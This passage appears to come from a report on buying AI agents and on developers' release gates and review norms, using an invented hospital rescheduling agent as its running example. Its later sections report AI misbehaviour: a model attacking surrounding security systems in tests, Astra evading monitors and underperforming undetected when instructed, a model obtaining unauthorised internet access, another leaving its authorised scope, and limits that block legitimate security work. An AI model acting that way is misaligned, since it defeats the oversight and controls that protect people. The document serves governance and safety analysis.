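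In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, which requires the AI models that agencies buy to follow the principles of truth-seeking, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideological neutrality (GovCIO, *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). The memorandum is due to lapse on 11 December 2027 (Digital Policy Alert, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*). Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for demanding little scrutiny of existing contracts. National security systems follow separate policies (OMB, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025).

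### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies use, wrote the most detailed US clause so far. The clause went through three versions in 2026. In the March draft, GSA wanted a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", but the June draft limited the licence to the purposes and work described in the contract, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). GSA also dropped a ban on components from outside the United States after industry objected.

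GSA issued the final text on 28 September. It took effect on 19 October for new solicitations, and contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. The text is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's own acquisition regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws or codifies it, though some law firms call it a final rule. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), dated 17 November, still treats the formal rulemaking as a separate process.

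The clause applies when a large language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It expressly includes agentic systems (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). Buyers get most of the clause's value from its notices. The deadlines below come from Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), except the one on weakened safeguards, which comes from FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

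| Event | Supplier's deadline for telling the government |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 calendar days before the change |
| The company behind the model withdraws it | 5 business days after that company's notice |
| Material change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or degrades performance | 7 calendar days |
| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the supplier actually knows of it |
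| Security incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

GSA's June draft would have required suppliers to ensure that a model was neutral and nonpartisan. Under the September text, suppliers need only make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend use at any time. This is probably better for the buyer, because an agency can act on a test result more easily than it can prove that a supplier broke a promise to be neutral.

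The terms for agents require the supplier of a system that works through intermediate steps to provide a summary of the recorded steps and an audit trail that the agency can retrieve, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The government does not get an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

The clause would still leave a gap for the invented hospital. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that GSA narrowed the 72-hour incident notice to events that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. An agent that acted on another organisation's system and left the customer's data intact might not trigger the notice. Suppliers are also the first to judge whether a change is material. A buyer that cares about scope should therefore add its own trigger to GSA's clause.

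### Ten questions for buying an AI agent

The next table applies these ideas to the hospital's purchase of a rescheduling agent. The questions and terms are invented, but several are based on the clauses above.

| Question to the supplier | Evidence that would count | Who uses the answer | Term that keeps it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which model, version and configuration are you selling, and which other companies run parts of it? | Version numbers and a dated list of components and subcontractors | Procurement staff, engineers | 30 days' written notice before any of these change |
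| 2. Which systems can the agent reach with the access we would give it? | A permission list that our engineers reproduce in a trial | Engineers | No new tool or permission without our signature |
| 3. What happened in tests where it had a reason and an opportunity to leave its scope? | Full logs for this version, failures included | Safety staff | Retest before every model update, and we may refuse the update |
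| 4. How well does it reschedule our patients? | A trial on past bookings that we choose and you have not seen | Safety staff, release authority | A minimum result, with a repeat trial after each update |
| 5. Who can stop it, and how quickly? | A timed drill in our own set-up, at night | Incident responders | Right to suspend at any time, and a new drill after each update |
| 6. Can we read the logs without your help? | One action traced from the log back to the instruction behind it | Auditors, incident responders | Right to audit, with a fixed retention period and log format |
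| 7. What has gone wrong for other customers? | Dated incidents and fixes, and calls to customers we pick | Safety staff, procurement staff | Incident notice within 72 hours, near misses included |
| 8. Which uses do you forbid or block, and can you change the limits remotely? | A written list and a trial of ordinary tasks for unexpected refusals | Lawyers, release authority | Notice of any change, and free exit if it blocks agreed work |
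| 9. Where do patients' data go, and who may train on them? | A data map that engineers check against network traffic | Privacy staff, engineers | No training without consent, the same duties for subcontractors, and a right to audit |
| 10. What happens if you close or we leave? | Financial accounts and a rehearsed export of our data | Finance and operations staff | Export in a standard format, proof of deletion, and payment in stages |

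Suppose the supplier announces on 1 June that version 4.3 will replace version 4.2 on 1 July. The engineers compare the new permissions with the old list, safety staff repeat the scope tests and the trial on past bookings, and the duty responder runs another drill. If the agent now opens pharmacy records, the hospital can refuse the update.

The hospital may not be able to keep version 4.2. If the supplier built its product on another company's model and that company withdraws it, the supplier cannot keep the old version running, whatever it has promised. GSA's clause requires only best efforts to provide access to the successor. The hospital's main protection would be the right to suspend the agent and enough staff who can still reschedule appointments by telephone.

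A small buyer will not get all ten terms from a large supplier. Advance notice, the right to refuse an update and the right to suspend are probably the most important to negotiate, because without them the other answers go out of date quickly. Large suppliers are often reluctant to let each customer audit them, and may send a certificate instead.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. This system consists of the organisation's AI policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and routine for correcting problems. A certificate shows that an outside certification body examined the system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller surveillance audit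 each year.

The certificate covers how the organisation works and does not establish that any particular product is safe. The standard sets no maximum error rate for an appointment agent and no test the agent must pass before accessing a booking database. Two certified companies may accept very different levels of risk, as long as each assesses its risks and follows its own process.

Buyers should read the certificate's scope line first, since it could cover the supplier's research office but not the product on sale. They can also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the supplier lists the standard's controls and justifies those it left out, and for the date and findings of the latest surveillance audit. They should also check whether a recognised accreditation body has approved the certifier. If the answers are good, the hospital could reasonably spend less time on how the supplier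 assigns responsibilities, but it would still need its own evidence for questions 2 to 5.

### Epic's sepsis model and the missing local trial

An older case from American hospitals shows why question 4 asks for a trial on the buyer's own records. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although researchers outside the company had published little about its accuracy.

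Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5. The result was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis.

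Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to their own hospital. Epic had also defined sepsis by billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria. So the lower figure does not prove that Epic's was false, but the disagreement gives buyers a reason to run a local trial. A supplier's accuracy figure means little until the buyer knows what counted as a correct answer, which patients were included, and how much tuning the model would need at its own site.

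The timing of a prediction also matters, because a warning adds much less once clinicians already suspect sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the model did about as well as chance when only predictions made before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis were counted. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The hospital's rescheduling trial needs similar care in scoring, because an agent could get a high score by handling easy bookings and leaving the awkward ones to staff.

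### AllHere and the supplier that ran out of money

In 2023 the Los Angeles school district agreed to pay AllHere, a small education technology company, up to $6 million over five years for Ed, a chatbot that would answer questions from students and parents and point them to school services. The district launched Ed in March 2024. By mid-June AllHere had put most of its staff on unpaid leave, and the district soon switched the chatbot off. It had paid AllHere about $3 million.

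A former senior AllHere engineer told The 74, an education news site, that the company had handled student data against the district's rules, including by sending it to outside companies unnecessarily. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors, alleging that she told them the company had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000. If the allegation is true, a district that relied on the same figures would also have badly misjudged the company.

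Audited accounts and a few calls to the customers AllHere claimed to have might have prevented this, but better questions about the chatbot's answers would not have. Payment in stages would have limited the loss. The buyer might also have caught the data problem with Question 9 if someone had compared the supplier's data map with where the data went. For a supplier like this, the most important contract terms are those that still work after it fails, because a right to damages is worth very little against a company with no money.

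### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, disagreed about who could limit the use of Anthropic's Claude models. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. Anthropic then signed a $200 million contract with the department, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. In September 2025 the department insisted on access for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises.

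Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not accept these two. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The government argued that Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and had misused laws aimed at hostile foreign actors.

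The courts have so far divided. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why it does it. They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised.

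Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treats "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in a report that Formosa Deportiva carried under ABC's headline. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

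Question 8 would have exposed the disagreement, but these parties already knew each other's position and could not settle it. A contract can still limit the damage from such a failure by listing the permitted and forbidden uses, requiring both sides to agree before either changes the list, and providing an orderly exit if they cannot agree. The buyer needs protection against a supplier that blocks agreed work through an update, and the supplier against a buyer that widens the permitted uses after signing.

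GSA's clause may make it harder for suppliers to forbid uses through their ordinary terms of service. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that the March draft came just after the government broke with Anthropic. The licence in that draft resembled the Pentagon's demand. GSA later narrowed the licence, but the final clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms. A supplier that wants to forbid a use would be wise to negotiate the limit into the order itself.

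### Do questionnaires reward good answers?

Many people who have filled in supplier questionnaires suspect, with some reason, that the company with the best writers wins. Canada's scoring method lowers the impact score for answers about mitigation, and M-26-04 allows suppliers to evaluate themselves, much as Ontario's hospitals reported on their own use of the surgical checklist. Long forms also favour large suppliers with compliance departments, whose agents may be no more likely to stay within scope.

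Buyers can ask for evidence that is hard to fake. A supplier can write "our agent respects all access limits" in a minute, but to produce complete test logs for a specific version, such as 4.2, it would have to run the tests or commit fairly elaborate fraud. The supplier could still choose easy tests, so the buyer should pick some of the scenarios.

Lawyers tend to prefer making a supplier's answers to procurement questions part of the contract, so that the buyer has a claim if an answer is false. This should discourage careless answers from solvent companies, but it would have done little for the Los Angeles schools, whose supplier became insolvent. It may also lead suppliers to answer so cautiously that engineers learn nothing from the answers.

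The more convincing reply is that the buyer should test the product. Michigan's researchers could challenge Epic's figures because they had the patient records and knew how to analyse them. GSA's clause gives the government a similar opportunity. A small hospital may have neither the staff nor the money, but several hospitals could share a test set and the cost of running it, as the GovAI Coalition shares its forms. Developers' agreements with outside testers raise separate problems of access and authority.

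Nobody appears to have compared buyers who used detailed AI questionnaires with similar buyers who did not, so the case for the questionnaires rests on reasoning and individual failures. They are still worth using to obtain logs, trials and contract terms. A hospital with one week for the purchase should send a short form and spend most of the week trying the agent on its own bookings.

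## Release gates: the conditions a model must meet, 2022–2026

The developer of a model decides that it is fit for release before a hospital can try an agent built on it with the hospital's own bookings. Developers of the most capable models began writing down conditions for that decision in the early 2020s. One of the first of these release gates appears to have failed before the public knew about the model it was meant to hold back.

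### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI established the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later used in a product. They had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

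According to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation in The New Yorker, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 through its Bing search engine. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance.

Reports from the time support part of this account. Fortune (2023) found a complaint on Microsoft's support forum from 23 November 2022, in which a user wrote that the chatbot had called him "irrelevant and doomed". A Microsoft spokesperson later seemed to confirm to Futurism that the company had tested the chatbot before launching it publicly. Neither report shows whether the board had approved the test. Microsoft said that the board reviewed GPT-4, but that review could have taken place after the Indian test and before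 the wider launch.

If The New Yorker's account is right, the board could review a model but could not stop one, because Microsoft controlled Bing. The companies may also have disagreed about whether the rule applied. They had agreed to review a model before its "first release", and someone at Microsoft could have thought that a trial with a limited group of users did not count as a release.

### The parts of a gate

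A release gate has seven parts, and a weakness in any of them can let through a model that should have been held back. The trigger determines which models and changes need a decision. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which extra conditions apply, and the test provides evidence about whether the model has reached it. The other four parts set out which safeguards must be in place, who decides whether they are good enough, when the developer may make an exception, and what record it must keep.

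AI developers set out release conditions in frontier safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company manages the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how it meets its obligations under Californian and European law. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The table uses version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

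| Part | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every frontier model planned for outside release, internal agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and significant changes in conditions of use | Models in outside use and, "in some cases", internal use | A model reaches a threshold of capability or use |
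| Capability threshold | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control | Known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research |
| Test | Automated tests with preset warning levels, then deeper study if needed | Similar tests, plus evidence such as monitoring after release | No fixed tests, but a strong argument for safety |
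| Required safeguards | At High, before release. At Critical, during development too | Enough to make the remaining risk acceptable | Anthropic's own plan for each threshold, with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry |
| Deciding body | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from a safety group. The board may reverse the decision | The same, with the Irish subsidiary's board overseeing risk in the EU | Anthropic, which aims to have outsiders review its reports |
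| Exception | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | None for rivals | Follows the industry recommendations only if confident that rivals do too |
| Record | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards, with some results made public | A model report, which OpenAI considers updating every six months for its most capable models | Published Risk Reports, with redactions |

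OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its newer Frontier Governance Framework uses a lower threshold that covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. This partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint that developers overlook hazards short of catastrophe. But the newer framework's top cyber tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, so the lower threshold does not make that tier easier to reach.

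OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the chief executive, has limited independence. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. OpenAI says explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster". Nobody below the board can refuse a release that the chief executive wants. Making one person accountable does have some merit, and the invented hospital does so by having its chief operating officer sign the approval.

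The required safeguards are also hard to check from outside. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the company had not stated how sure it needed to be. Anthropic's requirement for a "strong argument" has a similar problem, and the company admits that developers may disagree about what a good one looks like. Ideally, it would leave that judgement to third parties that govern every major developer.

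Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, is closer to the engineering tradition. When a model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level, DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public. The revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

### When rivals do not hold back

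OpenAI and Anthropic both let their safeguards depend on what other developers do, but they start from opposite positions. OpenAI's safeguards apply by default, but it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

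Anthropic plans to take some measures whatever other developers do. It also has separate recommendations for the whole industry, which it will try to follow when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If nobody knows what a rival is doing, OpenAI therefore keeps its safeguards at full strength, while Anthropic is committed only to its own plan.

This makes little difference for two of Anthropic's four thresholds, because the company expects to meet the industry recommendations anyway. The gap is wider for novel chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even a well-funded team could get round the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic itself plans to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as those it uses for known weapons, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

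The argument for such clauses is that one developer cannot control the total risk. Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. GovAI gives the change qualified support for a different reason. It considers honesty about a company's constraints better than commitments the company won't keep. It thinks the change's overall benefit depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react.

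In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the new version of the policy leaves Anthropic with almost no meaningful commitments about releases. He argues that because the company promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one, it can always convince itself when a release matters enough. He sympathises with the claim that nobody can know every red line in advance, but thinks failing to name any is a bad sign.

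Both sides have a point, and I would not treat the two clauses as equally weak.

OpenAI's conditions are specific enough that an outsider could notice if the company ignored them, because it has promised to acknowledge any adjustment. But they don't set a minimum level of protection, since safeguards slightly stronger than a reckless rival's might still be very weak. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it makes ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce this publicly.

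### What 300 clean test runs can show

A release gate depends on tests, and people easily read too much into a clean result. Suppose the hospital's supplier runs its scope test 300 times and the agent never leaves its scope. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% failure rate would therefore pass all 300 runs with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, which is about 0.049, or one time in twenty.

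Statisticians conventionally use that one-in-twenty level to set a 95% confidence limit. At that limit, 300 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or 100 failures in 10,000 uses. This is an upper limit, so the agent may fail far less often. The 95% limit does not mean there is a 5% probability that the true rate exceeds 1%, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

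Dividing three by the number of runs without a failure gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. A supplier would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 uses. For 300 runs, the upper limit is 1% if there are no failures and about 1.6% if there is one.

These figures assume independent runs, which test teams rarely have. The supplier may have written 30 scenarios and run each ten times. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 300 runs count as only 30, and the upper limit is 9.5%. More often, repeats are similar but not identical. A common approximation for the effective number of runs is n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of repeats per scenario and r measures their similarity from 0 to 1. With r at 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent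 runs, and the limit is about 5.3%. The supplier can't estimate r from clean results, because every run came out the same.

The scenarios may also differ from real use, because the supplier's staff can only test situations they think of. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. But some test designers choose unusually hard or tempting situations, so the failure rate could be lower in ordinary use than in their tests.

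Attackers change the calculation again because they look for the failures. If each attempt to bypass a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A test for dangerous capabilities can show that a model is able to carry out a difficult cyberattack, but if the model fails, someone with better tools or more patience might still get it to succeed. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one-time capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

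### Astra reaches the Critical level

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its framework to Astra, a model that might be more dangerous than any it had released. Astra performed well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

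The published framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The 2025 critique had already pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

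OpenAI paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, but stressed that it had not yet classified the model as Critical. This was less cautious than a practice it had described in May, of sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said of the new requirements that staff could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten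 AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as its first Critical model and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra also did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led trials, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

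OpenAI could reasonably say that by then it had specified the safeguards a Critical model needs. The post describes protections against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. But OpenAI apparently released Astra before publishing a revised framework, so outsiders could not compare those protections with a standard fixed in advance. The pauses were costly and probably sincere, but OpenAI wanted to release the model and wrote the release conditions itself, shortly before the model met them.

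OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, at first limiting access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with plans to extend it to more defenders later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work to fix security flaws. In tests with prompts designed to get round its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers and monitoring to catch the requests Astra did not refuse.

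Another test measured whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The large difference is encouraging, but the zero should be read with the same caution as the hospital's clean result. If OpenAI had run the test 50 times, for example, the upper limit on Astra's true rate would be about 6% in that simulated setting.

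OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the findings, but they weaken both the capability tests and the post-release monitoring that the gate depends on.

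### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had reportedly not stayed reliably within its authorised scope, a requirement the hospital also set for its rescheduling agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later named it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

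This is better evidence that a gate can work than the Astra release, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch when its competitors were releasing new models. OpenAI also seems to have acted on whether the model tends to stay within scope, which its published High and Critical thresholds do not measure because they describe what a model is able to do. The decision probably came from the stronger requirements for aligned behaviour that OpenAI introduced over the summer. OpenAI mentioned the decision only briefly and did not say which test the model failed or what result would have passed, so outsiders cannot judge how close the decision was.

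Holding back a public release also leaves open what happens to the model inside the company.

### Why a gate at public release comes too late

Before any customer sees a model, the developer's researchers train it and test it with software tools, and employees then use it for their own work. During this internal stage, OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the internet, Slack, code and company infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a test meant to provide evidence about safety caused harm.

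The Preparedness Framework applied to significant agents that OpenAI deployed only internally, and it required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. But until August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its main training runs, and did not monitor every training run or test that used tools. A rule about deployment can easily miss activity that people call a test, as may have happened with Bing in India.

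OpenAI has since added earlier gates. For Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

During that pause OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had suggested that safety cases could also inform decisions about internal deployment, and OpenAI's proposal would apply them even earlier, during training. The proposal's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

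The proposal would change the trigger from the release of a finished model to the continuation of a training run. The team would have to explain beforehand, in a safety case, why it is safe to continue, whereas under ordinary monitoring, training continues until someone finds a reason to stop it. In a hypothetical safety case, the team might argue that the next stage can proceed because the model has no route to the live internet, monitors would catch an attempt to find one, and investigators have explained every serious incident from the previous stage.

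Such a safety case would go out of date faster than one for an aircraft, because training changes the model that the evidence describes. Test results may reveal little about what the model can do after another week of training. The team would need to renew the case at set points during the run and whenever the model did something that contradicted it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The company was still working on the framework that would turn its guidelines into rules.

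By late October OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated online environments. Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that this would be worthwhile for a company acting alone. He argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

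Since 18 November, OpenAI has described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model advances. It has also built a central control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, without relying on each research team to build its own. The company is less definite about who decides. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open whether the people who want to continue a training run could also accept the case for continuing it.

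## Review norms: who may object, on what evidence and with how much time, 2024–2026

A review norm should settle whether the people who want to continue a training run may also approve the case for continuing it. The hospital's invented norm gives an outside reviewer two working days and the power to block a change, but it doesn't specify what happens when the reviewer can't tell whether a change is safe, or whether anyone may overrule a block. A fuller version would have six parts.

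| Part | The hospital's invented rule |
|---|---|
| Independence | The person who wants the change does not choose the reviewer or set the reviewer's pay. |
| Access to evidence | The reviewer can open the full test logs and try the agent on a copy of the booking system. |
| Time | The two days start when the evidence is complete, and the reviewer has at least four hours free of other work. |
| Power to block | The change cannot go live without the reviewer's approval. |
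| Burden of proof | The team must show that the agent stays within scope. If the evidence is unclear, the change waits. |
| Reason for overruling | Only the chief operating officer may overrule a block, in a signed note that answers the objection. |

Test results are often inconclusive, so the outcome of a review often depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a hospital tolerates at most one failure in 1,000 uses of an AI agent, and the supplier reports 300 test runs without a failure. That is too few runs to show whether the agent meets the limit. The change therefore goes live only if the burden of proof is on the reviewer rather than on the team proposing the change.

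Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company in March 2025 of putting the burden of proof on people who object to a release. According to Fortune (2025), he thought a new OpenAI post on safety favoured releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

Writing down the reason for overruling an objection takes very little effort. An executive who has to answer a specific objection may find that there is no good answer, and an auditor can later compare the overruled objections with what went wrong.

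### One week to test GPT-4o

By spring 2024 OpenAI had publicly promised not to release a model that scored above "Medium" risk until safeguards brought the score back down. It planned to launch GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in May, and by some accounts its safety staff had too little time to apply this rule.

Three people familiar with the matter later told the Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new protocol for testing catastrophic risks. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three complained that leaders "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", according to the Sun Journal's version of the report. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that the tests took a week and quotes an anonymous source as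 saying "We basically failed at the process." A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team also described the timing as "squeezed", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI also said that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o and it had used weaknesses in earlier versions of the model to build its tests.

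Both accounts could be true. A team can finish every test on its list in a week and still have no time to investigate an odd result. A week might be plenty for automated tests that staff have run many times, but this protocol was new. None of these reports shows that GPT-4o was dangerous or that longer testing would have changed its score. The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, since companies often plan events around dates they can move, but it would have made asking for a delay more awkward. The hospital's rule guards against this problem by starting the review period only when the evidence is complete, so the launch date has to move if the evidence arrives late.

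### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

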